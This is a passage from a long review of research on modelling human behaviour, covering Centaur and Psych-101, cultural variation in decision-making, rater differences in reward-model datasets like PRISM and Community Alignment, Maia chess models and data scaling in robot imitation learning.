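The models lost little accuracy without instructions, as Liu and Ding had found. They lost far more without the stimuli (what people saw) and the feedback (what people were told after each choice). Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone cannot account for the models' accuracy.

That conclusion is sound, but the results varied too much between experiments for the 75.7% figure to summarise them well. With only past choices to go on, the models performed at chance or better in 20 of the 27 experiments. The average is negative because they did worse than chance in the other seven, sometimes far worse. Oh and Gobet repeated the test on Centaur itself, and the results varied just as widely. With the contents hidden, Centaur kept about 80% of its advantage in a game with four slot machines whose payouts slowly change, but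 lost all of it when people chose between two products using expert ratings. The likely reason is that people often stay with the same slot machine for a while, but have only the ratings to go on when choosing a product.

A model that merely lacks information should do about as well as guessing, so the scores below chance need another explanation. In one learning task, hiding the contents worsened Centaur's score from 0.50 to 2.07, while guessing would have scored 0.69. The vague phrases must have misled it, and Oh and Gobet found signs of this in four other experiments, where the models did better with less text. The test therefore shows that the models use the contents, but it does not measure how much anyone could predict from past choices. Training a new model on the masked transcripts would measure that.

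Two other results count against the idea that these models rely only on shortcuts. Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order carried no information. It did change them in a task where people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. In the programming studies, Lehmen and colleagues found that Centaur depended less on earlier answers than Llama did and gained more from information about the task. The critics are still right that predictions in repetitive tasks rely heavily on past choices, so a good score in such a task is weak evidence that a model has learned how people approach it.

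### Prediction without explanation

Another objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour well but is not a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that such a theory has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to reproduce data from imaginary people whose memories did this as easily as data from real people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about Centaur while acknowledging how well it predicts. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories, but propose using them to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given experiment, so that researchers can see how much their theories could improve.

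A more specific objection for anyone who wants to infer goals is that Centaur does not separate what a participant wanted from how the participant went wrong. In the equation π = D(w, r), it estimates only the policy π, for any environment w that a user can describe. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even a perfect estimate would not be enough to determine the participant's goal.

Psych-101 could still help, because many of its experiments told participants what to aim for, usually as many points as possible. If participants really wanted points, the data record behaviour with known goals, which Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs to learn a planner. But participants may also have wanted to finish quickly, in which case some apparent errors reflected a preference for less effort.

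Binz and colleagues argue that a good predictor can help people find an explanation. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain participants' choices in the experiment with the expert ratings. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that weighs both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first rule. The new rule describes part of a human planner in a form that anyone can read, but it applies to only one task and the researchers still had to write it themselves. A method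 called GeCCo automates more of this work by having language models write psychological theories as short computer programs. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs matched or exceeded Centaur in the areas GeCCo's developers tested.

Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given the written versions of the experiments to people. In a typical go/no-go task, participants see a signal and must quickly press a key or hold back. Centaur is given a written description of the signal, with no time pressure. Because it predicts people's behaviour in one environment from a description in another medium, it may fail to predict mistakes that come from haste or poor eyesight. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that Psych-101 leaves out every experiment they could not put into words.

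### More people or more experiments

Oh and Gobet tested how well their models generalise to new people in the Psych-101 experiments and to 18 experiments that none of the models had seen, so the two kinds of generalisation can be compared. The first two rows below cover eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, which can all read equally long transcripts.

| | New people, trained experiments | 18 unseen experiments |
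|---|---|---|
| Scores of the eight models, in nats | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The best of the eight models gave people's choices 3% more probability than the worst in the trained experiments and 28% more in the unseen ones. Some of the unseen experiments asked for free numerical answers, which produce much larger scores and could have widened the gap. But the models still differ more in the unseen experiments when Oh and Gobet leave those out and calculate how far each model gets from guessing to perfect prediction. The eight models get 45% to 48% of the way in trained experiments and 26% to 45% in unseen ones.

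Model size explains most of the difference. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Centaur, can match Centaur at predicting new people if the fine-tuning adjusts enough parameters. But larger models were clearly better in unseen experiments. A plausible explanation is that training on 160 experiments teaches a small model nearly everything it needs for those experiments, but in other experiments a model has to draw on what it learned from ordinary text, and larger models have learned more from that text.

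The last row of the table understates the benefit of fine-tuning because it compares all the fine-tuned models, including very small ones, with one untuned model of 14 billion parameters. When Oh and Gobet compared each of the eight fine-tuned models with its own untuned version, all had improved on the unseen experiments, by an average of about 0.10 nats. The average improvement on the trained experiments was 0.19 nats, so roughly half of the benefit carried over. But one small Qwen model got much worse at predicting the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. Its score went from 0.28 to 0.63 after fine-tuning, where lower is better.

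Oh and Gobet also trained models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half of Psych-101. Successive doublings of the data improved the largest model's score on new people by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats, so more participants of the same kind would add little. But every subset contained all 160 experiments, so the comparison measured only the effect of adding participants. Oh and Gobet say they did not measure the effect of adding experiments, though they think it would probably be more useful.

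Measuring how much adding experiments helps would mean training models on, say, 20, 40, 80 and 160 experiments with the same total number of choices, and testing every model on the same unseen experiments. Schwarzer and colleagues did something similar with simulated robot arms, but there are no equivalent results for models of human behaviour. More experiments might also help less than expected if the training method, rather than the data, limits these models, which Oh and Gobet cannot rule out.

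### Psych-201 and the effect of training assistants

In 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* introduced Psych-201, a broader collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Researchers from many institutions contributed data, including studies of children and comparisons between countries. The records also include details such as participants' age, nationality and answers to questionnaires.

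The paper's main finding is that post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, makes models worse at predicting people. On average, models trained to follow instructions were 0.11 standard deviations worse than their raw versions, and models trained to reason step by step were 0.14 worse. These effects are small, but they appeared in almost every comparison. They are also growing. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 over four successive generations, while the raw models became better at predicting people.

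Overconfidence may explain part of the damage, with assistants picking the most likely human answer and ignoring the rest. It can't be the only cause, because assistants also name the most common answer less often than raw models do. The damage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, the paper suggests that raw models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Goal inference needs a model of human error, and that model has to describe these biases. A developer who uses a chatbot as a stand-in for human judgement is using a system whose training has removed some of them.

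Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur is also post-trained, and on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, it predicted people's behaviour better than the raw model by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

The researchers also used Psych-201 to test the popular technique of telling a language model about the person it should imitate. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, education and other details. The interview made almost no difference to predictions of what that individual did, even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. The person's earlier choices, which the models could read in the transcript, may already have revealed most of what the interview could add.

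Despite its size, Psych-201 does not separate the effects of the person from the effects of the task. Oh and Gobet note that no individual in it appears in more than one experiment. Suppose people in a memory experiment answer erratically and people in a gambling experiment answer carefully. The memory task may be more confusing, or the memory researchers may have recruited less careful people. Adding another hundred thousand participants to either experiment would not show which explanation is right. Eckstein and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people play all three of their games. A model trained on Psych-201 can learn how the people in each experiment behaved, but it has no examples of how one person's behaviour changes from one task to the next.

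### Chiron and other recent models

Some newer models start from information about a person instead. One is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues presented in November 2026 in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. It takes some of a person's questionnaire answers, essays or online posts, scores the person on up to 109 psychological traits, and predicts answers that the researchers have withheld. The training and test data include 1.4 million individual decisions.

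Chiron correctly predicted 52.2% of new people's withheld answers in 25 areas of behaviour that were part of its training in prediction. The best of the other models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, predicted 42.5%. In the four areas that Ye and colleagues had left out of this training, the figures were 39.1% and 37.0%. Chiron's lead shrank from almost ten percentage points to two, the same pattern that Oh and Gobet found. Even these four areas were not entirely new to Chiron, because all were questionnaires and at least one, the HEXACO personality inventory, had supplied material for its training in measuring traits.

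Chiron can also simulate whole groups of participants. Because published studies rarely include individual answers, Ye and colleagues took answers from language models and edited them until the averages, spread and effects matched the published results. In 15 studies held back from training, Chiron got the direction of an effect right 90.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 83.3%. The leading assistants also greatly exaggerated the size of effects, because their simulated participants were too much alike. Chiron's simulated participants showed no effect in 14 cases where people had shown none, compared with two to five for the other models, but they reproduced only 20 real effects, compared with 29 to 31. Chiron's training participants were partly invented, so although their averages are realistic, the way one participant's answers fit together may not be.

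A large number of experiments does not make training data broad if they all require the same kind of prediction. Socrates, a model that Oh and Gobet used for comparison, was trained on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 social science experiments, which is more experiments and more people than Psych-101 has. It predicts how answers are distributed across a population, given people's backgrounds. When Oh and Gobet tested it on Psych-101, where a model has to follow one person from choice to choice, one version averaged 8.65 nats, equivalent to giving each real choice a probability of about 1 in 5,700. A score so much worse than guessing suggests that Socrates was not producing answers in the expected form, so it probably exaggerates how little the model knows about people. Be.FM, which was trained on research papers, economic games and personality tests, improved modestly,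 and only on tasks that overlapped with its training.

### Whether ordinary text is varied enough

Some evidence suggests that researchers may not need to collect varied behavioural data, because language models have already read what billions of people wrote in all sorts of situations. On new people in Psych-101, Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58, almost as good as the 0.56 of specialised models fitted to those experiments. In a task with three slot machines instead of two, it did much better than the specialised model. On unseen experiments, a model without fine-tuning beat eleven of Oh and Gobet's fourteen fine-tuned models. Newer models without fine-tuning also predict people better than older ones, although Psych-101 is public and the newer models may have read parts of it.

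Yet fine-tuning on the 160 experiments in Psych-101 improved predictions in every one that Binz and colleagues compared, and it also helped in experiments from outside the collection. This suggests that ordinary text doesn't contain everything needed to predict behaviour. For example, economists and psychologists have written a lot about impatience, and Llama's training text must have included much of it. But when predicting choices between money now and more money later, Llama scored 0.73, which is worse than chance, while Centaur scored 0.43 (lower is better). General knowledge that people are impatient isn't enough to predict which offer a particular person will accept after turning down the last five.

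Part of the improvement may come from the model learning what the transcripts look like and which keys a participant can press, rather than learning about people. This probably explains only a small part, since most transcripts run to thousands of words and an untuned model can pick up the format from the first few trials. Further training alone does not explain the improvement either. Oh and Gobet tested models from the Hermes and Nemotron families, which their developers had fine-tuned on other material, and none predicted people better than the raw model it came from.

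Text seems to supply a great deal of breadth, and behavioural data seem to add to it, most of all in tasks close to the ones the data came from. Text may also offer something that records of choices lack, because people often write about what they wanted, why they failed and how foolish somebody else was. A language model may therefore have absorbed some of the shared judgements about irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann say are needed to infer goals. None of these tests would detect that, because they score predictions of what people choose or answer. The nearest exception is Ye and colleagues' comparison of Chiron's trait scores with people's own reports. The average correlation was 0.39, and the comparison covered traits such as anxiety and empathy, not what people were trying to achieve.

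## Whose behaviour the data represent

Psych-201 includes comparisons between countries, which is unusual for behavioural data. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reported that 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. The paper calls such participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

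### Local habits and human nature

A narrow sample would be enough if people everywhere behaved alike, and by the mid-1990s some researchers thought they did in the ultimatum game, where one player offers a stranger a share of a sum of money. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. Participants in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In 2000, three theorists built an evolutionary model that predicted this behaviour only if players knew each other's reputations. They concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness for a world in which reputations matter.

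Researchers then took the game to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and accepted them, much as the theorists' model had predicted before they added reputations. Henrich and colleagues imagine the theorists as members of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, with data only from Tsimane villages. The theorists' first model would have fitted those data well, so they would have seen no need to add reputations.

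People from different populations also make different errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not measurably affected. One suggested cause of the illusion is growing up among the square corners of modern buildings. A program that corrected everyone's judgements of length for this illusion would make a San forager's less accurate.

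### Patterns that recur in many countries

Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to have much in common, but they argue that researchers cannot tell from WEIRD samples which findings are universal and which are local. Two large studies have since tested some of the best-known findings about choice.

In 2020, a team led by Kai Ruggeri asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study of prospect theory. According to *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, the pooled answers matched the original results on 16 of the 17 questions, although most effects were smaller. When each country was analysed separately, 81% of the effects replicated. The replication rate ranged from 69% to 94% between countries but from 15% to 100% between questions, so the question mattered more than the country. Andrews and colleagues' study of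 subject pools found a similar pattern.

However, 14 of the 19 countries were European, and two thirds of the participants had been to university. Henrich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people from two industrialised populations avoided risk when they stood to gain money, as prospect theory predicts, while people from two small-scale societies sought risk. A survey with this sample cannot show whether that difference is general.

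For *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to make hypothetical choices between money now and more money later, such as $500 now or $550 in a year, with the amounts scaled to local incomes. They scored each person's answers from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient). National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores.

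People in every country studied made inconsistent choices, such as taking $500 now over $550 in a year but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one. Differences between countries explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in who made these choices. These inconsistencies therefore seem to have varied less between countries than impatience did.

Some of that impatience may be a response to inflation rather than a matter of taste. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted future gains most steeply where inflation was extreme. If prices rise by 50% in a year, 550 pesos next year will buy what 367 pesos buy today, so it makes sense to take 500 pesos now. An observer who left inflation out of the model would mistake this effect of the environment for a difference between people.

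National samples can also miss whole ways of life. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that the Tsimane discount the future ten times more steeply than WEIRD people do, and a typical national sample of about 200 is unlikely to include anyone from a village like theirs. *Universal time preference*, a 2021 paper that combined many studies, found the most patience in English-speaking Western countries and in Central and Northern Europe. Psychologists recruit heavily in these places, so a model fitted to their usual participants will probably underestimate impatience elsewhere.

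### Different goals, errors or understandings

Two groups can have different policies π in the equation π = D(w, r) for three reasons: they may want different things (r), make different errors (D), or understand the task differently, so that their w differs from the one the researcher wrote down.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that differences in how people interpret economic games may explain much of the variety in how they play. A player who sees the money as a gift from the researcher might share it differently from one who sees it as wages, even if both care equally about fairness.

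A low offer in the ultimatum game may come from little concern for fairness or from a belief that the stranger will accept it. In the dictator game the stranger cannot refuse, so this belief doesn't matter. Americans still offered nearly twice as much in that game as the Tsimane or the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, so beliefs about rejection cannot fully explain the difference. However, the groups may have understood both games differently.

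The same three explanations are possible when people compare a chatbot's answers. Suppose two groups of raters (people who score or compare answers) choose between a detailed answer and a brief one. The detailed answer is worth 2 more than the brief one to group A and 2 less to group B, and everyone follows noisy rationality with β = 1. A reward model trained on the combined choices without group labels learns a single value for both groups.

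| Source of the choices | Choose the detailed answer | Inferred value of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 88% | 2 |
| Group B alone | 12% | −2 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Four from A for each one from B | 73% | 1 |

When equal numbers of raters come from A, who prefer more detailed answers, and B, who prefer less detailed ones, their preferences cancel out and the model shows no preference about detail, although every rater has one. With four raters from A for each one from B, the model gives everyone detailed answers and treats the 27% of choices that favoured less detail as errors.

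Separate models would fit both groups, but they would not explain group B's choices, because different reasons could produce the same 12% share. The group's members may want brief answers. If so, a helpful chatbot should give them brief answers. They may want detail but give up on long texts before reaching the useful part. If so, the chatbot should give them detailed answers that are well organised. Or they may have taken "better" to mean "easier to read on a phone". If so, the developer should ask again with a clearer question.

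Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can give both groups the same goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their navigation game, to expose differences in error. They can also ask people to explain the task in their own words before starting. But when raters are told what to aim for, their choices show less about what they themselves want.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

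Two public data sets record which rater made each choice, so researchers can use them to study differences between raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots, some about their values or about controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the rater scored every answer on a slider. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the second data set, Meta's Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

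| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM covers more countries than Community Alignment, but its raters all speak English, found the work on an online platform and are more often White, Western and educated than people in general. Community Alignment has more data on each person, and for some prompts many people judged the same answers. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so if Kenyans and Canadians score a chatbot differently, the reason may be that they asked it about different things.

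Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on who did the rating. One model rose seven places when they counted only raters from Africa, and another fell seven places when they counted only raters from Asia. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. No model suited everybody, and even the most popular one among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a rater's first choice out of four.

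Recruiting varied raters does not help if the answers they compare are all alike. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement. If every answer is secular, the raters' choices cannot show whether they would have preferred a religious one. A record from a single lift likewise cannot show whether people would have preferred an option that was not available there.

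To see how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched each national population. Participants chose between answers selected to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study varied far less, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

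The researchers then had a language model act as a rater, always choosing the answer to each PRISM prompt that was closest to a given value, such as tradition. Chatbots fine-tuned on its choices among PRISM's original answers hardly moved towards that value. But when the rater chose among four deliberately different answers written by a language model, the fine-tuned chatbots beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The rater's preference was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the more varied answers. Meta used such varied answers in Community Alignment.

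### Reward models and unfamiliar raters

The most direct test of transfer between groups would train a reward model on one group, score it on another and compare it with a model trained on the second group. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a version of this test for individuals. Their model gives user u's reward for answer y to prompt x as

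r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · (shared direction + personal direction for u)

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the answer. The dot means multiplying each number by its corresponding weight and adding up the results. The shared weights are the same for everybody, and the personal weights record how each user differs from them.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the new one about 67%. The whole gain came from the shared direction. Removing the personal directions changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and weights fitted to one user predicted another user's choices about as well as that user's own weights did. The shared direction also worked just as well on 60 users who were not in the training data. There was no reliable evidence that personal directions were useful on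 PRISM either.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect personal differences. For artificial users with conflicting tastes, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while a separate direction for each user predicted 91%. The method also detected an artificial preference that the researchers had added to the PRISM data. They also corrected the published accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method for fitting personal reward models, which had been too high because of a bug in preparing the data.

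Zhang and colleagues' survey found large differences in what people want, so these results do not show that people want the same things. The existing reward model may represent answers in a way that leaves out what people disagree about, and the test on Community Alignment used only 200 users, all filtered for English. But uniform answers cannot fully explain the null result, because the answers in Community Alignment were deliberately varied.

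*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compares groups instead of individuals. For each of seven countries, the researchers fine-tuned copies of two general reward models on the preferences of some PRISM raters, then tested the copies on other raters from the same country.

| Reward model | Average accuracy before | After fine-tuning by country | Mexico before | Mexico after |
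|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older, smaller) | 58.6% | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Tülu 3 (newer, larger) | 62.6% | 62.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |

Fine-tuning on national data improved the older model considerably, but only to about the newer model's level before fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning what makes a good answer in general, rather than from learning national tastes. Fine-tuning the older model on a different country's data would show how much of the gain was general. The test sets may also be very small, since Oh and colleagues included countries with little more than 20 raters and held back only 15% of them.

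Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found a clearer failure of transfer in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained a reward model 25 times on Community Alignment, leaving out a fifth of the raters each time. The models did much worse on unseen raters who had at most finished secondary school. Their English was as good as the other raters', and they discussed similar topics. But nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, so the cause could be education or another difference between the waves.

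Other work confirms that the choice of raters affects how a model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that, across seven models, chatbots tuned on women's feedback wrote slightly less toxic text than those tuned on men's. *CRISP* (2026) cites growing evidence that strong general reward models do not always work well in other languages or where preferences depend on culture.

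Telling a language model to judge as a member of a group would is cheaper than recruiting people from that group. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), this instruction shifts all the model's ratings up or down, in a direction with no reliable connection to the group's views. Agreement with the group improves only when the shift happens to correct an error the model was already making.

### Skill

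People also differ in how good they are at a task. Chess is convenient for studying this because nearly everyone is trying to win and regular players have ratings. Since the goal is known, differences between strong and weak players come mostly from how they plan.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that learns from human games to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move. Maia consists of nine models, each trained on players at a different rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Someone who used the 1900 model to interpret a beginner's game might conclude that the beginner lost a queen on purpose.

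Lowering β would not solve this, because it only makes random slips more frequent. A beginner may miss the same kind of threat every time, even when it loses them the game. Maia can learn such habits because it is trained on weak players' moves.

Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one model for all skill levels. The researchers tested its accuracy and its coherence, meaning how well its predictions fit together across levels. Separately trained models can lack coherence, for example by predicting that players rated 1300 find a certain move, players rated 1400 miss it and players rated 1500 find it again. Few real skills disappear and return like that as ratings rise, and a model trained on all levels together can use the games of neighbouring groups to smooth out such inconsistencies.

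Two chess players rated 1500 may be weak in different parts of the game, which the rating doesn't show. The first Maia paper suggests that better models could reveal such differences. Most tasks outside games have no ratings, so a researcher has to measure skill before including it in a model.

### One model, one per group or one per person

Separate models avoid averaging people who differ, but each has less data. Suppose a developer wants to know only how often a rater prefers the more detailed answer. With n independent choices, the margin of error (two standard errors) is at most 1/√n.

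| Whose preference | Choices | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One typical PRISM rater | 19 | 23 percentage points |
| One typical Community Alignment rater | 67 | 12 points |
| A group of 100 PRISM raters | 1,900 | 2 points |
| Everyone in PRISM | 27,172 | 0.6 points |

The margins for groups are too small if members of a group disagree. A real reward model also has thousands of numbers to learn instead of one, so it can easily memorise the few choices it is trained on. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the general reward model it was meant to improve on. Adjusting their own method to a new user after five comparisons made it about one percentage point less accurate than leaving it unadjusted. With more comparisons, adjusting no longer reduced accuracy, but it did not improve it either.

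Modelling raters in a few groups takes fewer resources than modelling each one separately, but it only helps if the groups differ in what the model has to predict. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 raters into two clusters and gave each its own model. These models were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three did barely better than guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against grouping.

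A compromise called shrinkage starts from the shared estimate and moves towards a group's or person's own data as these accumulate. In its simplest form, the weight on a group's own average is

n / (n + k), where k = variance within groups / variance between groups

and n is the number of people sampled from the group. In Ruggeri and colleagues' study of impatience, at most 20% of the variance lay between countries, which makes k at least 80/20, or 4. With k = 4, a country's own average gets half the weight after 4 participants and 90% after 36. The less groups differ, the larger k becomes and the longer the estimate stays near the shared one.

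*PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to individual raters in PRISM. It builds on a pooled reward model that was trained on data from 1,113 raters and correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. A model for a group or a person has to beat that figure on new choices to justify the extra data.

Average accuracy is not enough to decide between these options, because it can hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when 100 people choose one chatbot for everyone. When all 100 were White Americans, non-White members of the American sample were worse off than when the 100 were representative. The sample as a whole was at least as satisfied, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White panel.

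## Which kinds of variety help in robot and game demonstrations

Robot developers often choose an unrepresentative group of demonstrators on purpose, recording only a few skilled people because they want the robot to do a task well. Researchers have now collected enough robot demonstrations to test whether this is wise, and to compare the effects of variety among people with those of variety in tasks and places.

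### Skilled and unskilled operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports an influential early test using robomimic, the team's set of tasks and recordings. People remotely controlled robot arms in five simulated and three real tasks, from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it. For four of the simulated tasks, the researchers collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from a group of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators.

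Programs that copied the six operators generally did worse than programs that copied the single expert, even though they had 100 more demonstrations to learn from. The table shows how often two copying methods succeeded at fitting a square nut over a rod. One method bases each movement only on the current situation, while the other also uses recent situations.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
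|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27% | 45% |
| Two experienced | 100 | 59% | 66% |
| Two experienced, two inexperienced | 200 | 47% | 73% |
| Two experienced, two adequate | 200 | 57% | 74% |
| The single expert | 200 | 79% | 84% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of the two experienced operators made the method without memory worse and the method with memory better. A possible reason is that a program with memory can use the last few movements to identify one operator's style and continue in it, while a program without memory mixes incompatible styles. Weak demonstrations can therefore help, but the same number of good ones would have helped more.

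The six operators were less skilled on average than the single expert, and Mandlekar and colleagues had no group of six equally skilled operators to compare with that expert, so these results do not show that differences between the six made their demonstrations less useful. The researchers also tested each program in the set-up where people had demonstrated the task, so the results cannot show whether variety helps in a new place.

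### More places or more demonstrations

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which record a person's movements in a form that a robot can copy. In the main experiment, people poured from a bottle into a mug and put a computer mouse on its pad in 32 environments, with different objects in each. The researchers then scored each program trained on these demonstrations from 0 to 1 in eight new environments with new objects, keeping the cap on the bottle during the pouring tests.

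Their raw scores include a direct comparison of breadth and depth. Each row below uses about 450 demonstrations in total.

| Environments, each with its own objects | Demonstrations in each | Score with the mouse | Score for pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Using all the demonstrations from the 32 environments, eight times as many, raised the scores only to 0.92 and 0.88. In another experiment, with 16 environments and four sets of objects in each, increasing the demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 did not help.

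Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of n, the number of environments with their own objects. Their scores give these fitted curves:

mouse: 1 − score ≈ 1.26 × n^(−0.68)

pouring: 1 − score ≈ 1.07 × n^(−0.58)

Each doubling of n therefore removes 38% of the remaining shortfall with the mouse and 33% for pouring. The researchers used the relation to predict that a score of 0.99 with the mouse would take 1,191 environments. This prediction goes far beyond the data, which consist of six points, none beyond 32 environments. The curve does not fit closely even within that range, since the last doubling removed 62% of the shortfall. Using the curve also means assuming that enough variety would eventually remove every error.

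New places were harder for the robots than new objects. After training with eight sets of objects in one environment, programs scored about 0.8 on both tasks with unfamiliar objects in that environment. After training in eight environments with one set of objects, they scored 0.60 with the mouse and 0.69 for pouring in unfamiliar environments. The researchers recommend visiting as many environments as possible, with one set of objects and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people followed this advice for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and in one afternoon collected enough data for success rates of about 90% in new places.

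Some of the variety came from a large collection of images, which other researchers had used to train the vision network that the programs started with. Without that earlier training, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The robots therefore relied on ordinary images, much as Centaur relies on ordinary text.

From demonstrations at tables that differ only in lighting and clutter, a robot learns to recognise a mug anywhere, but it gets no more information about why somebody is pouring the water. In the example of the two lifts, the second building did help an observer identify a person's goal, because the same buttons had different effects in its faulty lift.

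### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *π0.5* that a robot system from the company Physical Intelligence can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Cleaning a whole room takes 10 to 15 minutes and many steps, such as putting the dishes in the sink and wiping up a spill. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in a variety of real homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory recordings, and pictures and text from the web. Black and colleagues credit these sources with much of the robot's ability to cope with new homes. They consider it infeasible to cover such long tasks just by recording robots in more places.

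Simulated homes are easier to count and control than real ones. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compares programs that learned 17 basic tasks in different numbers of simulated kitchens, then attempted the same tasks in ten new kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Layouts × styles | Success in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 1 | 29.6% |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 39.6% |
| 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 44.7% |

Increasing the number of kitchens from 5 to 25 added only new styles and raised the success rate by ten percentage points. Increasing it from 25 to 2,500 also added 45 layouts, but raised the success rate by only about five more points. Much of the benefit therefore came from a modest amount of visual variety. A program generated the demonstrations for all three versions, so the comparison does not show whether variety among people helps.

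Human demonstrations can work without any recordings of robots. *RDT2* (2026) describes a model trained on images, text and people's movements with hand-held grippers. The model could use unfamiliar robots in unfamiliar places to pick up a named object or wipe a table, although its success rate was not high.

### Tasks, robot bodies and demonstrators

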